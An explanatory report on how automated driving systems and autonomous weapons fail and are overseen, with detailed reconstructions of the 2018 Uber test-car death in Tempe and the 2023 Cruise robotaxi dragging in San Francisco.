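# How self-driving cars and armed patrol robots fail, and how their safety is assured

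## How these machines decide and what counts as an unexpected failure

An automated driving system is hardware and software that together do all the driving, so nobody has to watch the road while the system operates as designed. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Driverless taxis run in several American cities, and armed forces have used weapons with some autonomy for decades, mostly in air defence. Machines of both types have killed people. In some cases a part had broken or a person had been careless, while in others every component worked but the machine did something its makers had not foreseen.

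### From the kerb to the brakes

Suppose a person steps off a kerb 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car's sensors, typically cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), return coloured pixels and clouds of points. Software groups some of these into an object and classifies it as a pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle or something else. It tracks the object across successive frames to estimate its speed and direction. A prediction step then projects where the object could be over the next few seconds. This projection depends heavily on the class, because a pedestrian, unlike a lamp post, can turn or stop. A planning step picks a path and speed that stay clear of the predicted positions, and a control step turns the plan into steering and braking. The cycle repeats many times a second.

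The car industry takes its vocabulary from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an association of engineers. The standard calls these steps, together with signalling and sounding the horn, the "dynamic driving task". The term does not cover choosing a destination.

A one-second delay in the early steps can cause a collision even if the brakes work and the planner responds correctly to the information it has. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 14 metres a second. If the brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 14 metres to stop (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). If braking starts half a second after the person first steps off the kerb, the car stops after about 21 metres, 9 metres short of them. If the software mistakes the person for street furniture for one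 more second, the car is still doing nearly 30 km/h when it reaches them.

A weapon that picks its own targets follows much the same loop. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, as summarised in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, sensors detect characteristics such as heat, movement, shape or speed, and the system compares them with a predefined target profile. A car that mistakes a bag for a person usually makes a needless stop, whereas a weapon that mistakes a harmless person for a target fires at them.

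### What the human is there to do

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). A level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. The level also describes the role the design assigns to the human, and that role does not change if a driver fails to watch the road.

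The nearest equivalent for weapons is the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies weapons by who selects the target, and its classes match the driving levels only roughly.

| Arrangement | What the machine does | What the human must do | Time the human has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance (Levels 1 and 2) | Steers, controls speed, or both | Watch the road throughout and correct mistakes | No guaranteed warning |
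| Conditional automation (Level 3) | Drives, in set conditions | Stay ready and take over on request | At least several seconds |
| Automated driving with a safety driver | Drives, under test | Watch the road and take over when the system errs | No guaranteed warning |
| Driverless operation (Level 4) | Drives, and stops itself if it cannot go on | Nothing on board; remote staff may advise | The system cannot rely on anyone stepping in |
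| Remotely operated weapon | Carries the weapon and relays images | Aim and fire | As long as the situation allows |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Selects and engages targets | Watch, and stop an engagement that goes wrong | Enough to prevent "unacceptable levels of damage"; no figure |
| Autonomous weapon without supervision | Selects and engages targets | Judge beforehand where and when to activate it | None after activation |

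With driver assistance, the human supervises the system, and SAE International expects them to notice trouble without waiting for an alert. At Level 3, the human may look away but has to respond to a request to take over, and the system keeps driving for several seconds after the request. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers more than 80 metres in three seconds. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes trips more plainly, as those where you must drive throughout, those where you will need to drive if prompted, and those where you will not need to drive for any reason.

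Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines* that a Level 4 system is defined by its ability to operate without a human driver, but that companies may still put a safety driver in the car during development. Safety drivers are paid to take over when a test vehicle's system fails. Their job is close to that of a driver using driver assistance, except that the system may need no help for hours, which makes it harder to stay alert for the moment when it does.

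A driverless vehicle may still get help from a person elsewhere. In remote assistance, that person responds to the vehicle's requests for information or suggests a path, while the system keeps driving. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for an object too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Remote driving, in which the person steers or brakes in real time, does not count as automation.

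The Department of Defense also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which may find, track and rank targets and even time the shot, provided that an operator has selected the individual target or specific group. A whole type of target, such as one model of tank, is too broad to count as a specific group. Supervising a weapon that selects its own targets is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because one of the main uses the directive foresees for operator-supervised weapons is defence against attacks that are time-critical or too numerous to handle one by one, when a person has the least time to object.

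The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, American policy does not require a human in the loop, and the common reading that a person must approve every shot is a myth. The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are common in policy debate, but Outlook India notes that they are not agreed legal categories. In July 2026, Just Security warned in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people routinely conflate the more exact terms too, which can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment.

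There is at least some international agreement on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. In September 2026 an expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a text by consensus. According to OhmyNews' *네 마리에 18억, 미국서 거래된 개의 실체*, the text describes such weapons as systems able to identify, select and attack targets without human intervention and so cause loss of life. By that definition, whether a walking robot with a gun is an autonomous weapon depends on whether it can identify, select and attack a target without a human.

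### Where the system may work, and how it stops

Level 3 and Level 4 systems are designed to work only under certain conditions, such as particular roads, weather, speeds and times of day. These conditions are called the system's operational design domain, and they can be very narrow. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

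A system that leaves its domain, or has a fault it cannot drive through, needs to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 system has to reach it without human help. Depending on the fault and the surroundings, the standard allows the car to pull off a motorway before stopping or to stop in its lane. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) has described the term as ambiguous. This is a practical problem because a car stopped in fast traffic and one parked on the shoulder both meet the definition.

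Both ideas also assume that the system will detect when it has left its domain or when something is wrong. If it misreads the scene and nothing contradicts the misreading, no fallback starts.

The American directive similarly requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intended. If they cannot, they must break it off or get more input from the operator. The Department of Defense adds that minimising failures does not mean weapons should never engage targets, which would make them useless.

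### Four sources of harm

Harm from these machines can have four kinds of causes. A part can break, as when a radar sensor fails and the car can no longer reliably detect objects ahead. The design can be inadequate even though nothing is broken, which is called a functional insufficiency, as when working cameras and software fail to recognise a person carrying a mattress. A human can fail in an assigned role, as when a driver using driver assistance falls asleep. And someone can misuse or attack the machine, for instance by jamming the signals that a drone uses to navigate. Several of these causes can contribute to a single death. For example, a functional insufficiency often does no harm until the person assigned to catch it is not watching.

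Official definitions of failure differ. SAE International defines a system failure as a malfunction, and excludes momentary lapses in driver assistance that result from inherent design limits. Under this definition, a system that misses an obstacle it was not designed to recognise has not failed, even if someone dies. The Department of Defense's definition is much broader and includes human error, malfunction, coding errors, cyber-attack, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

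Of the four, functional insufficiency is the hardest to list in advance, largely because of how engineers now build perception software. They can write down the ways a brake line might leak, but they build a pedestrian detector by collecting a great many labelled images and adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the labels. No line of the resulting code defines a pedestrian, so nobody can find the faults by reading it. Engineers have to find them by testing, and there are too many cases to test. If a street scene has ten attributes, such as lighting, rain, clothing, posture and what the person is carrying, and each can take ten values, there are ten billion combinations. Most are harmless and many resemble each other, which is why these systems work as well as they do, but no one knows beforehand which ones are the exceptions. Safety engineers have written separate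 standards for this kind of hazard.

Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* adds two complications for weapons. An adversary will use camouflage and deception to create conditions that the training data lacked. And although most AI systems stay fixed after training, some can keep updating in use, so the system in the field is no longer quite the one that was tested. The commentary is about what such weapons could do, and the recent incidents it cites do not involve weapons that were learning in combat.

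### Unexpected by whom

On 15 June 2026, a DoorDash delivery robot drove into an active police scene in Chandler, Arizona, and did not turn back when officers warned it off. The police had to call the company, which sent a technician to remove it. A spokesperson said the robot had done exactly what it was trained to do by stopping and waiting safely, according to Geo News' *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (2026). No one was reported hurt. The robot may have operated as the company intended and still done something the officers plainly had not expected.

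Definitions of failure in the lethal cases differ in the same way. SAE International defines a failure by the designer's intentions. The Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target. Neither definition mentions what the victim could have expected, although a pedestrian who assumes that an oncoming car has detected her is relying on the machine as much as anyone.

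A robot's designers and operators can have entirely different expectations of how it will be used. In 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remotely operated robot, which The New Republic's *Are we entering the era of killer police robots?* called the first known case of American police using a robot to kill. The robot may have been adapted from one built for bomb disposal. If so, its designers intended a different use, but its operators got exactly the result they wanted. Because people deliberately chose to use the robot this way, the killing was not a failure of automation.

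For each case, it helps to ask what the designers expected the machine to do in that situation and what the person in charge believed it would do. Almost every victim is surprised, so the victim's surprise can't be used to classify the cases, but it does matter in deciding who should be held responsible for the death.

### How good the record is

Investigators have documented road deaths involving vehicle automation in detail. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) states a probable cause for each crash it investigates and makes its evidence public. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists two completed investigations, into a 2017 shuttle crash in Las Vegas and a 2018 pedestrian death in Tempe, Arizona. Two more, both into January 2026 incidents involving Waymo robotaxis, were still open when the agency last updated the list in April.

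Since 2021 the federal road safety regulator has also required companies to report crashes that involve automation. Teoh and colleagues examined 1,692 records on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and, after removing duplicates, counted 977 incidents. Most were minor and none was fatal (the Tempe death came before the reporting rule). The data have gaps because companies write the incident narratives themselves and no national rule makes them publish the miles they drive. Still, outsiders can count the reported incidents and read the companies' accounts of them.

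Nothing comparable exists for most automated weapons, the main exceptions being some air-defence accidents that official inquiries examined. For newer weapons, the evidence is a handful of wartime reports. In June 2026, a Ukrainian drone developer claimed that ten drones had lost their communications link and used onboard software to identify and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. Homeland Security News Wire repeats the claim without independent confirmation.

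The evidence is better for a Russian drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. According to Outlook India, a New York Times investigation found that people directed the drone towards the station and software then chose the specific target, probably propane tanks. Investigators recovered an Nvidia computer from the wreckage. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the drone apparently had no antenna for contact with an operator, and that Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded it was fully autonomous. The two accounts differ on how much people decided. Neither shows a malfunction, and the drone may have done what the people who launched it wanted.

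There appears to be no verified case of an armed four-legged robot, commonly called a robot dog, killing anybody as of mid-November 2026. On the public evidence, the closest any has come is in Haiti. On 12 November President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador released a video of robot dogs with guns on their backs alongside his troops at a stadium in Port-au-Prince. Matthews (2026), in *Machine-gun-armed robot dogs appear in El Salvador's Haiti offensive*, found no independently verified evidence that a robot had fired, and officials have not disclosed how the robots are controlled or whether a human must pull the trigger. ČT24's *Salvadorská armáda chce s místními silami potlačit gangy, nasadila i robotické psy* reports that no shots are audible as one of the robots runs about the stadium, and cites BBC Mundo as saying it is unclear whether the army used them in the assault itself. Bukele's government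 chose what to film and release, so the lack of gunfire in the video is weak evidence either way.

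## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lights. Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had built its own automated driving system into the car, a Volvo XC90, and the system had been driving for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car.

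The fullest accounts are the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its *Vehicle Automation Report*, which covers the software. Both rely heavily on logs that Uber supplied, and the group that produced the second included Uber and Volvo staff. Data from Volvo's own recorders matched Uber's figures for the car's speed and movement, but could not show how Uber's software had labelled Herzberg.

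### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg was walking from the median, on the car's left, towards its lane. The table is based on the NTSB's published log.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None; outside the car's path | None |
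| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, as are all later labels) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Static and along the left lane, alternating | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | Software plans to steer round her |
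| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering plan no longer works; software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Suppression ends; alert sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Vasquez turns the wheel |
| 0 | 39 | – | – | Impact |

The car slowed slightly before the alert because the software had planned to slow for a right turn at the next junction, not because it was reacting to Herzberg.

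By a rough calculation, which is not the NTSB's, the radar detected Herzberg at more than twice the distance the car needed to stop. At 44 mph, or 19.7 metres a second, the car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, which is close to the 350 feet (107 metres) that investigators gave for the gap at first detection. If it brakes at an assumed 7 metres per second every second, it needs 19.7² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 28 metres, to stop. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, which increases the distance to about 41 metres. The system logged no sensor faults, and the radar's range was sufficient, so the failure was not one of sensor range.

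### A new object at every change of label

Uber's system normally predicted an object's path from its past positions (its tracking history) and a "goal" typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to travel along that lane. But whenever the system changed an object's classification, it stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as new. With only one position, it could not determine which way the object was moving and usually predicted that it would stay where it was.

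This happened to Herzberg repeatedly, and each new label made the software treat her as static. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software treated her as a vehicle or cyclist following the left lane. Neither prediction put her in front of the car, although her successive positions were getting closer to its lane. The software assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path.

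The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and the NTSB report does not fully settle why. Its factual section attributes the failure to the absence of a crosswalk, because the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Its analysis says that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing where there was no crosswalk, and attributes the wrong labels to the general difficulty of recognising objects. The second explanation fits the design better, because the crosswalk rule affected how the software predicted people's paths, not how it classified them.

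A correct label might still have helped. If a pedestrian was away from a crosswalk, the software could still use their observed motion to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It had no fallback for someone whose label kept changing.

Uber knew that people crossed roads this way, but relied on its safety drivers to deal with the hazard. It trained them with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met real ones. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

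### One second without braking

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had calculated that Herzberg was in the car's path. It then held back the brakes for a second, as Uber had designed it to do.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software began one second of "action suppression," withholding any planned braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the safety driver took over. It did not alert the driver when that second began. If braking within the limits could prevent the collision once the second was up, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

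By this definition, an emergency already required more braking than the software could apply. Unless the hazard moved away or was a false detection, waiting a second could only make the collision harder to avoid, so the design made hard braking least likely in the most serious emergencies.

Uber designed its system this way because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and the company did not want the car to make violent manoeuvres in response. This was a real concern, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash behind it. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB did not attribute any of these to unnecessary braking. It accepted that a pause might be technically reasonable in a system still under development,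 but found that designing the car not to brake when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

It is hard to say exactly how much difference the pause made to Herzberg. By another rough estimate, the car was 22 metres from her when the pause began, too close to stop within Uber's limits. If it had started braking at once, it would have hit her at a little over 30 mph instead of 39. Under the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash on how quickly braking could build up, it would have hit her at a speed in the low 20s. A slower impact might have saved her life, but the best chance to avoid hitting her was in the earlier four seconds, when the system kept changing its label for her.

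After the crash, Uber phased out action suppression and let the software brake to reduce the force of a collision. It told investigators that false alarms had not increased. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so those tests are weak evidence of how often the same software would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph.

### Volvo's brakes, switched off

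The XC90 came from the factory with Volvo's City Safety system, which provided collision warnings and automatic emergency braking and could detect pedestrians and cyclists. With Volvo's help, Uber had arranged for the system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The car therefore had more protection against hitting a pedestrian when a human drove it.

Both companies gave technical reasons for turning off Volvo's system. Their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for which system had priority if both sent a braking command. Uber later moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority. When testing resumed in December 2018, nine months after the crash, Volvo's system stayed on.

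Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done in Tempe, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. It calculated that the system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 of the variations, the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

These figures probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. Volvo was modelling its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The results also seem better than the system's stated limits would allow, since it could detect pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph and reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course. When it drove the same model at the Tempe car's speed towards a dummy pushing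 a bicycle, the car either stopped before reaching it or slowed considerably. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

### What Uber's re-simulation shows

Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version classified Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross into the car's path, and Uber said it would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

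The test is good evidence that the sensors had collected enough information to avoid the crash, which agrees with the stopping-distance calculation. It is much weaker evidence that the new software was safe, because Uber's engineers knew which case it had to pass and could have fixed that failure without fixing others like it. A single replay also cannot show how often the new version would brake for a pedestrian who stays on the kerb. Because Uber had changed many things at once, the result does not show which change made the difference. The investigators reported Uber's result, and there is no sign that they reproduced it.

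### The phone and the empty seat

Because the software's braking was limited and Volvo's system was off, Vasquez was the only remaining safeguard. Her job was to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake.

The safety driver was watching her phone for much of the trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The last glance began about six seconds before impact, and she looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, which drivers used to note unusual events. However, the tablet recorded no interaction in the last 19 minutes, and a video service's records show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the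 trip.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. In a police test at the scene, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a stand-in for her from 637 feet away. A driver going 44 mph would probably not have noticed her from that far, since the officer was looking for the stand-in. But the investigators found that the street lights made her path much easier to see than it appears in the car's dark video.

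Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to monitor the driving and the other to record what the system did. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to one person. The company said that a tablet had made recording easier and that the change let it run more cars. But the second person had also watched the road, and their presence would have made it harder for the other to watch television.

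Uber banned phone use and had cameras to enforce the ban, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. In the roughly ten months to February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking the rule, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Decades of research had already shown that long experience with a system that seldom fails makes people worse at supervising it.

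### Weak management and light rules

Uber's unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, did that job as well. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, report that the company promoted values such as "do the right thing". Uber replied that it had safety policies and procedures, though no formal plan. Some of those policies existed mainly on paper. Uber required drug tests before employment and after a crash, but Vasquez took neither. (A police specialist who examined her at the scene found no grounds for a test, and the NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor.)

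After the crash, Uber created an independent safety department, put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Engineers have since written safety-management standards for testing self-driving cars.

Arizona required very little of companies testing automated vehicles. A 2015 executive order allowed the vehicles on its roads as long as someone, inside or outside the car, could direct the vehicle if needed. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies testing empty cars to state that their vehicles met a few criteria, including being able to reach a minimal risk condition. Cars with a person inside faced no requirements beyond ordinary traffic law, so Uber filed nothing. The state treated the presence of a safety driver as enough and did not ask how the company kept that driver attentive.

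California, by contrast, already required a permit and specialised driver training. Pennsylvania published guidance four months after the crash, and officials there said the events in Tempe had strongly influenced it. Under that guidance, companies testing above 25 mph should either put a second person in the front or give a lone driver extra training. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death, but by November 2019 the state had not changed its requirements for other companies.

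### The finding and the prosecution

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated system because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It said Uber contributed through inadequate safety risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing their "automation complacency", and it attributed all three failures to the company's "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired.

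Tests found methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood at a level that investigators said strongly indicated impairment. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet to the north. The median also had decorative brickwork that looked like a path across it. The city replaced the brickwork with rocks after her death.

The NTSB does not assign legal blame in its findings. The driver's inattention was the last failure before the crash, but Uber's test design meant that one person's inattention could be enough to kill someone. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a concurring statement.

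Only the driver, Vasquez, was convicted of a crime. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The offence was an "undesignated felony", which a court can later reclassify as a misdemeanour. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

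The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Uber's rules required her to watch the road throughout, not just wait for an alert. If waiting had been her job, she could not reasonably have been expected to respond in time, since the alert came a fifth of a second before impact. The article classifies the car as Level 3, which would imply that role, but the NTSB describes the system as intended for Level 4 and still under test. Uber did little to help Vasquez stay attentive, which is the stronger point in her favour.

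### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations. In two of them, it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated driving systems on public roads, and to judge whether each company's safeguards were adequate. It asked Arizona to require an application setting out how a developer would manage crash risk and inattentive drivers, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to urge other states to do the same. Finally, it asked Uber to finish setting up a full safety management system.

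In letters dated 11 December 2019, the NTSB (2019) asked for replies within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) answered on 6 March that mandatory reports would not be appropriate at that time. It knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information, and considered voluntary disclosure the best and quickest way to achieve transparency and safety. The lack of agreed measures made the reports hard to grade, but it was a weaker reason for not collecting them. When the NTSB finished its investigation, only 16 companies had voluntarily submitted a report, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

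The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* listed recommendations on automated vehicles that still needed action from NHTSA and others. The crash-reporting rule that NHTSA introduced in 2021 does not require a safety plan beforehand. Another developer has since acquired Uber's unit, and the NTSB closed its recommendation to Uber on 26 April 2024, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still lists no federal safety risk management requirements for tests on public roads, and describes the self-assessments as voluntary and unevaluated.

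## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, then pulled forward, dragging her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The robotaxi had nobody inside, unlike the car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, which had a safety driver behind the wheel.

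General Motors owned about 79 percent of Cruise, which operated the robotaxi. The NTSB did not investigate, so the fullest accounts come from two firms that Cruise hired. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, examined what the company told regulators, and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Philip Koopman (2024), a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advised readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

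### Seventeen seconds at Fifth and Market

The robotaxi and a Nissan waited side by side at a red light and pulled away when it turned green. The woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The table uses Exponent's timings and two early speeds that Koopman took from Exponent's graphs.

| Seconds from impact | Speed (mph) | What happened | What the software did |
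|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | 5.5 to 13.5 | She crosses the robotaxi's lane | Predicts she will be clear in time; keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | 15 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, waiting for oncoming traffic | Keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | No response |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.5 metres) ahead | Tracks her only intermittently |
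| −0.25 | 19.1 | – | Detects something in the lane; brakes and steers right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her | Records a side impact |
| 0.23 | – | The left front wheel runs over her | Keeps braking |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops | – |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 | The car drags her forward | Starts a pull-over |
| 5.8 | – | The wheels are out of step with each other | Detects a malfunction; starts to stop |
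| 8.8 | 0 | Final stop, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on | – |

### Could it have missed her?

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It assumed that drivers take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and the Nissan struck her only 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Glare or the pillar beside the windscreen would have kept some drivers from noticing that collision. Once she was in the lane, no human could have reacted in time.

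The conclusion is reasonable, but the margin is small. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided her if it had begun braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. If the same limit applies to a human driver, one who braked within about 2.1 seconds of seeing the Nissan hit her would have stopped in time. That figure is a rough estimate, not Exponent's, but it falls within the firm's range of reaction times.

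The robotaxi had the same 2.1 seconds. It had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute, and its camera recorded the Nissan hitting her. Yet Exponent wrote in its summary that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to that collision. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.78-second figure, unless the blacked-out passages explain the discrepancy.

Koopman argues that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian by reacting only to her arrival in its lane. To do so, it would have had to brake the instant she landed, with no time to detect her. It sent the braking command about half a second later. Exponent says that braking earlier in that half second might have made the impact less severe, but did not calculate by how much.

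The stronger criticism is that the software ignored a collision a few feet away. It predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that could cross, but checked them only for conflicts with the robotaxi's route. It had no step for checking whether two other road users might hit each other and whether one of them might end up in front of the car.

Koopman also objects that the robotaxi had more than doubled its speed several seconds earlier, while the pedestrian was still crossing its lane. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as necessary for the pedestrian's safety, and he thinks the robotaxi may have violated it. The car's prediction that she would leave the lane in time was correct, but the extra speed left it less time to respond to whatever happened next.

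### Why it moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated its severity from the type of object and the side of the car that made contact. For more serious collisions, the car made an emergency stop and stayed put. For less serious ones, it could make an "outermost lane stop", moving to the edge of the road to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic.

To work out which side of the car had hit something, the software looked up where it had last tracked the object. The car's body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors used for this step. They could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

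As in Tempe, the software had trouble classifying the person the car was about to hit. Its error after the impact was in locating her. Exponent found that the trouble with classification made no difference by then, because Cruise's system treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person.

It took a second error as well for the robotaxi to move again. It was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere further to go. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled in its digital map, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

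There was plenty of evidence that she was under the car. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Her body resisted the car's movement, and the left front wheel spun. The dragging ended only after a monitor for mechanical and software malfunctions detected that one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others. Without that monitor, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over. After the detection, the car took three more seconds to stop. Exponent calls this an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that the stopping mode it used is designed to slow the car gradually.

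Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident, so this was largely a case of functional insufficiency. It criticized the robotaxi much more strongly for driving on than for the first impact. It said an alert human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

### When the fallback is the hazard

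Moving out of traffic after a minor bump is sensible in itself, since other cars can run into a stationary one. Cruise's robotaxis had also already drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets and obstructing emergency crews. Koopman suspects this criticism influenced the design, though he offers no direct evidence.

The choice of fallback depended on the car correctly identifying what it had hit and where. It is least likely to do so in a collision, because the object is too close for some sensors and may be underneath. Mistaking a minor bump for a serious crash leaves the car blocking a lane for a while, but the opposite mistake can make it drive over someone. These harms are so unequal that the software should have required strong evidence before moving the car. Koopman proposes that no car should move after a crash until the system has established where every nearby pedestrian is, including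 anyone under the car, and that it should wait briefly for remote assistance.

A stationary car would have given the remote staff time to look, but how much they would have helped is uncertain. They connected from Arizona within five seconds, when the car was already moving. According to an interviewer's notes, one operator recalled the woman being "flung onto hood" and said you could see and hear the bumps. Exponent's reconstruction puts her face down on the road before the robotaxi reached her, so the operator may have confused the two cars. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of the two operators in those notes, and Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation never established exactly what the team saw. There is no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash.

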